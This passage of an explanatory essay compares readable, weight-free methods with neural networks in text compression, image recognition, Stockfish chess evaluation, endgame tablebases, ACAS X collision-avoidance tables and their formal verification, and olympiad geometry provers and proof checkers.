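| the | nurse (2), chart (1), door (1) |
| nurse | read (1), closed (1) |
| read | the (1) |
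| closed | the (1) |

After "the", the most likely next word is "nurse", with a probability of 2/4. Using the two previous words makes the prediction more certain, because only "door" follows "closed the". But if the text continues with "opened the", a pair that never occurs in the two sentences, the model falls back on the row for "the" and predicts "nurse". The counts don't connect opening with closing, or either of them with doors.

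More text helps, but the number of possible word sequences grows too quickly with their length for the text to cover them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, most of which never occur in any document.

Even so, such tables often agree with a neural network. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared the predictions of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with those of a large set of rules based on n-gram counts from the same training text. Some of these rules skip some of the preceding words. The transformer's top choice matched that of the best rule 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures are generous because Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the transformer predicted, while a working program would have to choose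 the rule in advance.

In *Infini-gram*, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a table predicts human writing. They indexed 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and based each prediction on the longest matching context, with no limit on its length. The predictions were right 47% of the time. A person could read the lookup method in minutes, but the index takes up around 35 terabytes, at about seven bytes per token.

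These percentages also weight all tokens equally, though many are easy to predict. In a worked sum, counts may predict the words around the answer well but be useless for predicting the answer itself. An n-gram table cannot do the addition, apply its counts for one word to a similar word, or use a fact from ten pages earlier.

### Why good prediction makes short files

Text compression is a more demanding test because it scores the probability a program gives to every character of a long text. If a program gives probability p to the character that comes next, storing that character takes −log₂ p bits. Doubling the probability saves one bit (He 2026, *tufazip*).

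Arithmetic coding achieves this in practice. The coder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. In the small table above, after "the", "nurse" gets 0 to 0.5, "chart" gets 0.5 to 0.75 and "door" gets 0.75 to 1. If the next word is "door", the coder keeps that quarter and divides it among the words that could follow. When the text ends, the coder stores a number from the final slice. In binary, every number from 0.75 up to 1 begins with 0.11, so "door" takes two bits, while "nurse" takes one. To unpack the file, a program runs the same predictor and checks at each step which slice contains the stored number.

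Training a language model also minimises the average of −log₂ p, so it directly improves the model's ability to compress text (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

Exact arithmetic is valuable here because the compressor and decompressor must compute identical probabilities, or everything after the first difference will be decoded incorrectly. *cmix-obias*, a recent compressor that uses some floating-point shortcuts, includes a test that checks whether a processor's built-in estimates for division match those of the machine that compressed the file.

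### How far simple compressors get

Both main contests use the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The simplest programs compress this text poorly. In *The Hutter Prize*, an episode of his podcast, Bell tries a few lines of Python that replace each run of a repeated character with the character and a count. English rarely repeats a character several times in a row, so the first 100 million bytes grow to 189 million. Giving common characters shorter codes shrinks the same 100 million bytes to 64 million.

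The table shows results for the full billion bytes, mostly from Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. The totals include the decompression program.

| Program | Method | Total size | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| lzw | List of strings seen so far | 367.6 MB | 2.94 |
| gzip | Pointers to earlier copies of a string | 322.6 MB | 2.58 |
| zpaq | Several predictors, combined using learned weights | 142.3 MB | 1.14 |
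| durilca | Counts of what follows each context | 127.8 MB | 1.02 |
| fx2-cmix | Many predictors, combined using learned weights | 110.8 MB | 0.89 |
| nncp | Transformer that starts untrained | 107.3 MB | 0.86 |
| tufazip | Transformer that starts partly trained | 105.4 MB | 0.84 |

Durilca is essentially a character-level n-gram model that falls back on shorter contexts when a longer one has not occurred before. This method dates from 1984. The table of counts starts empty and fills as the program reads. Although Durilca relies on counting, its compressed file is only 21% larger than tufazip's.

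The programs can also be very short. The zipped source code for the decompressor is 671 bytes for lzw and 4,760 bytes for zpaq. The zpaq code is probably a few hundred lines, which a programmer could read in a day. But zpaq used 14 gigabytes of memory while running, and durilca used 13, so an auditor can check how such a program collects its statistics but not the statistics themselves.

### Record entries that learn while they run

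The Hutter Prize pays for improvements on the same file but limits contestants to about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, without a graphics processor. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists fx2-cmix, from September 2024, as the current record. Orav and Knoll give its total as 110,793,128 bytes in *fx2-cmix*, with 441,463 for the compressor and 110,351,665 for a self-extracting archive. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes.

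The record holder is not free of learned weights. It belongs to a family of programs called context mixers, in which many small predictors each estimate the probability that the next bit is 1. In its basic form, the mixer turns each estimate pᵢ into a score sᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), multiplies it by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The combined probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Σwᵢsᵢ))

Suppose two predictors give 0.8 and 0.4, and both have a weight of 0.5. Their scores sᵢ are 1.39 and −0.41, and the combined probability is 0.62. If the bit turns out to be 1, the mixer adds r × (1 − 0.62) × sᵢ to each weight, where r is a small learning rate. With r = 0.1, the first weight rises to about 0.553 and the second falls to about 0.485. The mixer repeats this for every bit of the file. A reader can follow every line of the procedure but could not guess what the weights would be halfway through compressing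 Wikipedia.

Nncp and tufazip take this further by training an entire transformer as they process the text. Tufazip starts from two pretrained layers, shrunk to 4.33 megabytes, and copies them into twelve layers with 163 million weights in total, which continue to change as the text comes in. The decompressor repeats the same training, so the file doesn't have to contain the final weights. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that this takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. Tufazip ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark when it was submitted in September 2026. By late November, a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, none of which relied on a neural network alone. Readable prediction methods may therefore still add something to a network, but the leading programs use both.

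### Language models with and without their weights

A large language model trained in advance can produce a far smaller file, if the model's own size isn't counted. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. A much smaller example is Fabrice Bellard's *ts_zip*, whose download is 159 megabytes, according to a comment in everlier's Hacker News thread.

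| Model | Compressed text alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 83 MB | about 140,000 MB |
| ts_zip, 169 million weights | 135 MB | about 295 MB |

Chinchilla's 83 megabytes would beat every entry in the earlier table, although it had an advantage because its training data included Wikipedia. Counting its weights brings the total to 140 times the size of the original text. Ts_zip ends up only slightly ahead of gzip.

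On the full billion-byte file, durilca's table of counts compresses better than ts_zip, even when the size of ts_zip's weights isn't counted. ts_zip is well ahead on the first 100 million bytes, with 1.11 bits per byte against 1.30, but over the whole file it improves only to 1.08, while durilca reaches 1.02. This is probably because durilca's table keeps growing while ts_zip's weights stay fixed. A table fitted to the text at hand can therefore make up for a lack of general knowledge if the text is long enough.

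*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting a model's size as part of the compressed total has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings made up for its extra size. The essay proposes testing programs on future changes to Wikipedia instead, with a limit on computing power. This would be a better test of general language ability, but counting the model's size is still useful for finding out what a small program can do.

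A test on future text would also be properly held out. The current file has been public for two decades, so contestants can tune their programs to it. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) says that entries often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and that nobody knows whether the winning programs capture grammar, meaning or just layout.

### Recognising photographs

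Text is at least already a sequence of symbols, whereas a photograph is a grid of brightness values, nearly all of which can change with a new angle or different lighting. Code can find objects on a video-game screen because the game draws them much the same way each time, but dogs in photographs have no fixed shape or colour.

The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The early winners used hand-designed features. One of these, SIFT, divides a small patch of the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measures the strength of edges in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. The winning programs were wrong on about 28% of photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

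In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with 60 million weights, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks were down to 3.6%.

Even the 26% result depended on learned weights. People designed the features, but a training algorithm decided how much each one counted towards each category. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) later replaced the first layers of a network with filters calculated from a formula and matched AlexNet's accuracy, but the network still needed trained layers above them. No program entirely without learned weights appears to have come close to even the 2011 result.

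## Tables and integer arithmetic in chess engines and aircraft collision avoidance

Unlike a photograph, a chess position reaches a program as exact symbols for which piece is on which square, so hand-written programs have done very well at chess. In 2020, Stockfish's developers ran something close to a controlled experiment on what learned weights could add to the leading free chess engine. They kept its search and replaced its readable method of judging positions with a small neural network.

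### Scoring a position by hand-written terms

Like other chess programs, Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies before it plays. It assumes each side picks its best move, and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Its evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops.

The crudest evaluation adds up piece values, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, lists the other terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, including where the pieces stood, how freely they could move, pawn formation, threats and king safety. Most terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blended the two according to how many pieces were left.

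Take an ending in which each side has a king, a rook and five pawns. White's king is on g1, the rook on d1 and the pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black's king is on g8, the rook on a8 and the pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7. So few pieces remain that only the endgame values count. The material, pawns and kings mirror each other and cancel out. In a 2022 copy of the code from Stockfish, these terms are left:

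| Term | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the rook can usefully reach (12 for White, 5 for Black) | 165 | 100 | +65 |
| Rook on a file with no pawns | 26 | 0 | +26 |
| Correction for how hard the position is to win | | | −32 |
| Total | | | +59 |

The correction starts at −110, adds 12 for each of the ten pawns and 21 because there are pawns on both wings, and subtracts 63 because both kings are still at home. The code then rounds 59 down to a multiple of 16, which gives 48. A pawn is worth 208 on this scale, so White is ahead by about a quarter of a pawn.

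Any chess player can follow the claim that White's rook is more active. The sizes of the numbers are harder to defend. The developers tuned them by playing a huge number of test games, so even the readable evaluation contained fitted constants, like the points on the seizure card. Cafiero quotes Claude Shannon's 1950 warning that any chess principle probably has counterexamples. A reader who understands one score still can't predict the engine's move, because the move depends on millions of scores.

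### A network that runs on whole numbers

The replacement is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on f5". *Stockfish NNUE* counts 41,024 of these facts for each king. Each fact has 256 weights, so the first layer has 10,502,144. The same weights are used for both kings. The other layers have about 17,000 weights in total.

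When a knight moves to an empty square, one fact per king becomes false and another becomes true. The engine subtracts the old fact's weights from its running totals and adds the new fact's weights, instead of recomputing the totals from scratch. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, although *Chess AI* (2021) notes that the network still took about twice as long as the hand-written evaluation.

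All of this is finite arithmetic. The first layer uses 16-bit whole numbers, and later layers use 8-bit weights, from −128 to 127. A unit in the second layer multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and a constant, divides by 64 and clamps the result to between 0 and 127. For example, if its only non-zero inputs are 100 and 127, with weights of 12 and −3, and its constant is 500, the sum is 1,200 − 381 + 500 = 1,319. Dividing by 64 and dropping the remainder gives 20.

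Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so the network gives a position the same score on every machine. The developers rely on this. They label changes to the code with a number such as 1444646, the count of positions the engine visits in a standard set of searches, and anyone who runs the same searches should get exactly that count. (A search split across several processor cores can still vary, because the timing of the cores affects it.)

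The integers are rounded versions of the trained weights, so the arithmetic is exact, but its results can differ from those the original weights would give. A participant in *Basic NNUE questions* (2021) put the resulting error at no more than about a tenth of a pawn for ordinary scores.

Integer arithmetic lets people reproduce the network's result, but they may still have no idea why it came out as it did. A person can look up what a first-layer weight belongs to, and might find that the knight on f5 adds 43 to the 17th running total. But that total has no name, and neither do the 32 units it feeds into. For the rook ending above, the network would return a single number with no list of terms behind it. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user complained that the old evaluation had a dozen factors which matched human thinking and which he could switch on or off,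 whereas the network has thousands of unknown ones.

### What the swap gained

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match between the two versions, with ten seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. The network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, scoring 63%, a lead of 93 Elo points. In a second match, with twice the time and eight processor threads, its lead was 89 points. Both versions had the same time, so the network version won despite its slower evaluation.

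The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on one type of processor. With a minute per side, the engine gained 104 rating points between version 8 in November 2016 and version 11 in January 2020. It gained another 105 by September 2020, when version 12 introduced a neural network, though some of that gain came from other changes.

The gap later widened to about 250 points, according to a copy of the project's wiki in *SF wiki exploration*. That would give the network version an expected score of 81% against the hand-written one. This comparison is less fair than the first, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written evaluation in 2020 but kept improving the networks and adjusting the search to suit them.

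For three years the engine used the network when material was fairly even and the faster hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead. This hybrid at first gained about 20 points. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that by then it made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and added only about two points. The developers had also hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it had not. In three test matches of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

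In version 16.1, a second, smaller network took over the easily decided positions. The developers dropped it too in May 2026, partly because its judgement was poor. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) mentions a game in which the engine seems to have misjudged a fortress, a position that the side with fewer pieces can hold. The difference in material was above a fixed threshold, so the engine sent every position to the small network. A developer could trace the fault as far as the threshold because it is an ordinary line of code.

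People still choose some of the chess concepts the engine uses, but training now determines how much each one matters. Stockfish 18 (January 2026) added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 (September 2026) added inputs for pairs of pawns.

### How strong an engine can be without a network

The 93 points separated two programs that were both far better than any human. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, the last release without a network, would be level with the human world champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. One contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* ran version 16 with its network removed and found it was still among the top 14 or 15 engines.

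Much smaller programs also play well. Thomas Ahle's Sunfish is 131 lines of Python, excluding comments and blank lines, and is rated above 2,000 on the website Lichess, the level of a strong amateur. (Lichess ratings are on a different scale from those of the Computer Chess Index.) Its classic version searches ahead and evaluates positions by adding up the value of each piece and a bonus for the square it stands on. A programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. The engine 4ku, written for a competition with a 4,096-byte limit, is considerably stronger, but its dense code is harder to follow.

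These programs owe most of their strength to search, which needs little code because the rules of chess are exact and short. Even Stockfish's first neural network owed a lot to search, because the developers trained it to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. Its weights were therefore a compressed record of a readable program's search results. More recent Stockfish networks learn from positions scored by Leela, another engine with a neural network.

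### Endgame tablebases

A table can store the exact results of a search if there are few enough positions. The complete table for chess that Russell and Norvig dismissed could never exist, but people have computed the part covering positions with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. These endgame tablebases give the correct result for every such position except, usually, those where castling is still possible.

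A program fills a tablebase by working backward from the end of the game:

1. List every legal position with a given set of pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Whatever remains is a draw.

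The program can also record the number of single moves to mate. Suppose White has three moves, one leading to a draw and the others to positions where Black is mated after 12 or 8 more single moves. White chooses the faster win, so White's position is won in 9. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the program has to complete the tables for those sets first.

The procedure for generating chess endgame tables fits on a page, but the tables are huge. Ronald de Man's Syzygy tablebases take up about 1 gigabyte for up to five pieces and 150 gigabytes for six. The seven-piece tables cover some 424 trillion positions and need about 17 terabytes, even though compression reduces them to less than half a bit per position.

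A table allows perfect play but gives only the result and a distance, with no reasons for the moves. Some seven-piece endings require more than 500 moves to force mate, and no human can see any progress during most of those moves. After playing through a shorter six-piece example, the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner does. According to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, Stockfish reports a score of 200 pawns when its search enters a tablebase win. The user can see from this score that the position is won, but not how a person might win it.

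An auditor can establish that a tablebase is correct without reading it. If the table stores distances to mate, a short program can check every entry against the entries one move away. For example, a position listed as a win in 9 must have a move to a loss in 8 and no move to a quicker loss. If every entry passes and all the checkmates are right, the whole table is correct. The auditor then needs to trust only the checking program, its version of the rules of chess and the computer that runs it.

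Exact endgame tables add little to a modern engine's results. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results, reports that six-piece tables added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 8 but only 2.7 to version 15. With its network and deeper search, version 15 already played most of these endings well enough without the tables.

### How ACAS X decides when to warn a pilot

Aircraft collision avoidance also relies on tables that a program computes in advance. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and revised them over many years, and interactions between the rules made further changes difficult. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes its successor, ACAS X, a family of systems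 that includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft and ACAS Xu for drones.

Its designers did not write rules for when to warn. They wrote a model of an encounter between two aircraft, consisting of the possible situations, the probability that each leads to another after a given instruction, and a cost for every bad outcome. A near collision costs a great deal. Warnings cost a little, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no reason. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem backward from its last step, then finds the instruction with the lowest expected cost in every situation:

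cost of an instruction = its immediate cost + the average cost of the situations that may follow

In a toy version, only the height difference between the two aircraft varies, and it can be zero, small or large. If it is zero when they pass each other, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. At each earlier step, the system either stays silent or tells the pilot to climb, which carries a penalty of 20.

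| Height difference now | If silent, next step | If climbing, next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | none 80%, small 20% | none 10%, small 90% |
| Small | none 10%, small 40%, large 50% | small 10%, large 90% |
| Large | large 100% | large 100% |

The calculation starts one step before the aircraft pass. If they are at the same height, the average penalty is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 for staying silent and 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 for climbing, so the table stores "climb" and 120. If the height difference is small, the average penalty is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for staying silent and 20 for climbing, so "climb" is again the better choice. If the difference is large, staying silent has no penalty.

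Those results supply the costs for the step before. With a small difference, silence now costs 0.1 × 120 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 20, while climbing costs 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 22. Here it is better to wait. The finished table is:

| Height difference | Two steps before passing | One step before passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | climb (50) | climb (120) |
| Small | stay silent (20) | climb (20) |
| Large | stay silent (0) | stay silent (0) |

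The system waits when the difference is small and there is still time because of the probabilities and penalties, not because anyone wrote a rule for it. If the penalty for a warning were 10 instead of 20, the same calculation would give "climb" in that cell as well, so anyone reviewing the system should look closely at that penalty.

The real tables also cover variables such as each aircraft's climb rate and the system's last instruction to the pilot. In flight, the system estimates the current situation from its sensors about once a second. The estimate usually falls between situations in the table, so the system averages the costs of the nearest ones, allows for sensor uncertainty, and gives the instruction with the lowest total cost.

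### Compressing the ACAS Xu table into networks

ACAS Xu instructs a drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that it is clear of conflict. It looks up the choice in a table, using seven quantities that include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous instruction. An early version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on many aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes.

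The resulting prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Each had six layers of 50 units, and together they had about 600,000 weights. They matched the table closely but not exactly, so checking the table no longer established what the drone would do.

Guy Katz and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reluplex* (2017). Each unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, but 300 units allow 2^300 combinations. Their program, also called Reluplex, considers a unit's two cases separately only when necessary, which often rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. It either proves that a property holds for every input in a given range or produces an input for which it fails.

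The team tested ten properties. One was that the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best choice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team tested it on. Another was that the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This failed on almost all the networks tested. A third was that if the last instruction was a gentle left turn and the other aircraft is far above or below, the network either continues the turn or cancels it. Reluplex found a case in which it did neither. The designers had already seen this fault in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining. Reluplex ran out of time on some other combinations of property and network.

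Each of these properties concerns a single instruction, but a collision depends on a series of them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined entire encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once and another aircraft that flew in a straight line, they found starting positions from which the networks steered the drone into a collision. This shows that the earlier proofs did not guarantee that the networks would avoid collisions. It is not evidence against the systems now in service, because the networks were a research prototype.

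Integer arithmetic would help with this kind of checking. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that a network can violate a property that a verifier has "proved" if the verifier ignores floating-point rounding. A network that uses only integers, like NNUE, avoids this problem as long as the verifier follows the same integer operations. A computer would still do the checking, and a person would read only the property and perhaps the verifier.

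### What an auditor reads

Nobody can audit gigabytes of ACAS X costs by reading them, but the model of an encounter, the dynamic programming algorithm and the code that looks up the answer in flight can be audited by hand. As with a tablebase, a short program can confirm that the stored costs follow from the model by recomputing each entry from the ones it depends on. In the toy table, it would check that 0.1 × 120 + 0.4 × 20 equals 20.

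A tablebase program uses the exact rules of chess, but ACAS X relies on an encounter model whose probabilities are estimates of how pilots and aircraft behave, and whose penalties for different outcomes are judgements. A table can be computed correctly from a model that leaves out a dangerous manoeuvre. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues therefore used the geometry of two flight paths to prove when a climb or descent instruction is safe, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared the results with the table in a version of ACAS X then under development and found that in some situations the table's instruction was not safe by their criterion. An auditor can read the few formulas that make up this criterion and have a computer compare them with the table.

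## Mathematics: deduction engines and small proof checkers

Jeannin and colleagues used geometry to prove when an instruction to a pilot is safe. Programs can also find geometric proofs automatically, some using only hand-written rules and others also using a neural network. Researchers have run both kinds on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

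### Deriving facts from fixed rules

Most of these programs use an engine with two parts. The first, a deductive database, is a fixed list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". An early version had 75 rules. The second, algebraic reasoning, handles sums and differences of angles, lengths and ratios. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that runs the two parts in turn until neither adds a new fact. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

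For example, take a triangle with corners A (1, 3), B (0, 0) and C (4, 0). A perpendicular from B meets AC at E, and a perpendicular from C meets AB at F. The line t touches the circle through A, B and C at the point A. The task is to prove that t is parallel to EF. Three rules from any geometry textbook give the following steps:

1. BEC and BFC are both right angles, so B, C, E and F lie on one circle.
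2. Angles on the same chord of a circle are equal, so the angle from EF to AC equals the angle from AB to BC.
3. The angle between a tangent and a chord equals the angle on the other side of the chord, so the angle from t to AB equals the angle from AC to BC.

Algebraic reasoning then treats the direction of each line as an unknown number. An angle is the difference between two directions, so steps 2 and 3 become

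AC − EF = BC − AB
AB − t = BC − AC

Both EF and t therefore equal AB + AC − BC, so the lines are parallel. The proof doesn't use the coordinates, but we can use them to check the result. AB, AC and BC have directions of about 72°, 135° and 0°, so EF and t both have a direction of about 207°, which is the same as 27° because turning a line by 180° leaves its direction unchanged.

The engine finds such matches with Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations. It handles ratios the same way after taking logarithms, which turn division into subtraction. A geometry teacher could check the list of rules in an afternoon and follow a finished proof line by line.

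### Adding a point

The engine can derive facts only about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need another point. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A person might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. D isn't in the original problem, and there are endless other points to try, most of them useless.

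Trinh and colleagues built AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction engine with a transformer of 151 million weights that suggests the extra points. The engine first derives everything it can. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the network proposes a point, and the engine tries again with that point added to the diagram. The network doesn't determine whether a step is valid, so a bad suggestion wastes time but should not lead to a false proof.

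The network learned without any human proofs. Like Stockfish's first neural network, it trained on data generated by a readable program. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each derived fact back to the facts it depended on. Sometimes the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion or construct the objects in it. That point became an example of a useful addition. This process produced 100 million different theorems, 9 million of which needed an added point.

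### The same problems without a network

Algebra can prove geometry theorems without adding extra points. In 1978 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that gives every point coordinates and turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations. It then divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the conclusion follows, apart from degenerate cases such as two points coinciding.

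A simple case is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Let the ends of the diameter be (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point be (x, y). The point lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0, and the angle is right if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. The second polynomial multiplies out to the first, so dividing it by the first leaves a remainder of zero. Every step is exact, but harder problems produce enormous polynomials. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) notes that such proofs are of limited interest to human readers.

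Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a laptop and solved 15, even though their software could not express four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each. When the method failed, it usually ran out of memory within five minutes. It also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

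In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues kept the idea of adding points but replaced the network with hand-written heuristics. Their program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of a sample diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint that falls on a circle. In the triangle above, the three perpendiculars from the corners to the opposite sides meet at H (1, 1). The midpoint of AH, (1, 2), lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo would list it as a candidate.

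HAGeo picks one candidate at random, recalculates the list, and repeats this for six rounds before running the engine. If the engine finds no proof, HAGeo starts again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo uses coincidences in the diagram only to decide where to look, and the engine still has to prove whatever it uses.

The table also includes a hybrid from *Euclid-Omni* (2026), in which a language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 100,000 synthetic problems, suggests points to an engine.

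| Method | Solved (of 30) | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 | Up to a few minutes on an ordinary processor |
| Engine with older hand-written heuristics | 18 | 1.5 hours on 250 parallel workers |
| Wu's method alone | 15 | 5 minutes per problem on a laptop |
| Wu's method and the engine | 21 | 5 minutes per problem on a laptop |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (24 on a recount) | 4 graphics-processor workers per problem, and 10,000 ordinary ones shared between problems |
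| Faster engine with random points | 25 | 60 seconds per run and 1.5 hours in total, on 64 processor cores |
| HAGeo | 28 | The same |
| *Euclid-Omni* | 22 | 90 minutes per problem |

An average IMO gold medallist would score about 26 on these problems, counting part marks.

The most surprising result is that adding points at random solved as many problems as using AlphaGeometry's network. AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the network. Duan and colleagues' engine solved 15 alone and 25 when it tried random points. Their engine took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 43 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, so it had time for many more bad guesses. The older heuristics may have looked weak in 2024 partly because they ran on a slow engine.

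Duan and colleagues also compiled a harder set of 409 olympiad problems. With up to 2,048 attempts per problem, adding random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263, while AlphaGeometry solved 177. But Duan and colleagues had reduced AlphaGeometry's search to fit their 64-core machine, and AlphaGeometry still used its own, slower engine. A cleaner comparison would run the network and the heuristics with the same engine. Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems.

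AlphaGeometry2, which combines an improved engine with several language models, solved all 30 problems in the original set. A network can therefore still do slightly better on these problems, but hand-written heuristics solve most of them on far less hardware.

### Whether the problems were new

The 30 problems come from contests held between 2000 and 2022, and Trinh and colleagues published them as a test set in January 2024, almost two years before HAGeo appeared. HAGeo's designers could therefore have seen every problem while choosing their heuristics. They also tested HAGeo on IMO problems from 2024 and 2025, and it solved each within 20 seconds, but those problems were also public by then. The designers do not describe setting aside any of the 409 problems during development.

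So this was not a held-out test, but overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the heuristics are few and general, and choosing points at random leaves little to tune. Trinh and colleagues checked AlphaGeometry's synthetic training data and found none of the 30 problems in it.

A bigger limitation is that AlphaGeometry's language could express only about 75% of IMO geometry problems, and the 30 problems all came from that group. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

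HAGeo needs no learned weights to find a proof, but a person or a language model still has to translate each problem into the engine's language. When Duan and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4o, fewer than 20% of its translations passed a numerical check without human help.

### Checking a proof with a small program

AlphaGeometry's score drops to 24 on the recount because one of its published proofs is wrong. Duan and colleagues found that the ninth step of its proof for a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a bug in the engine. The engine both produced and checked the step, so only a human reader could catch the error.

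The de Bruijn criterion requires a system to write out its proofs in enough detail for a small independent program to verify them. Users then need to trust only that checker, so the system that finds the proofs can be large and unreliable.

Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, follows this design, and its checker is called the kernel. Estimates of the kernel's size vary, partly because its boundary with the rest of Lean is not sharp. In the forum discussion *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), van Doorn tentatively put it at 20,000 lines, while an earlier exchange (Henson and Böving, 2024) gives only a couple of thousand. Two independent checkers for Lean proofs, nanoda and lean4lean, have 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including some that only format output.

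Checkers for simpler languages can be smaller still. In Metamath, the only rule of inference is to substitute one piece of text for another, and some of its verifiers are a few hundred lines long. But the verifier treats definitions as axioms, so, according to nLab, a separate and more complicated program must check that they introduce no contradictions.

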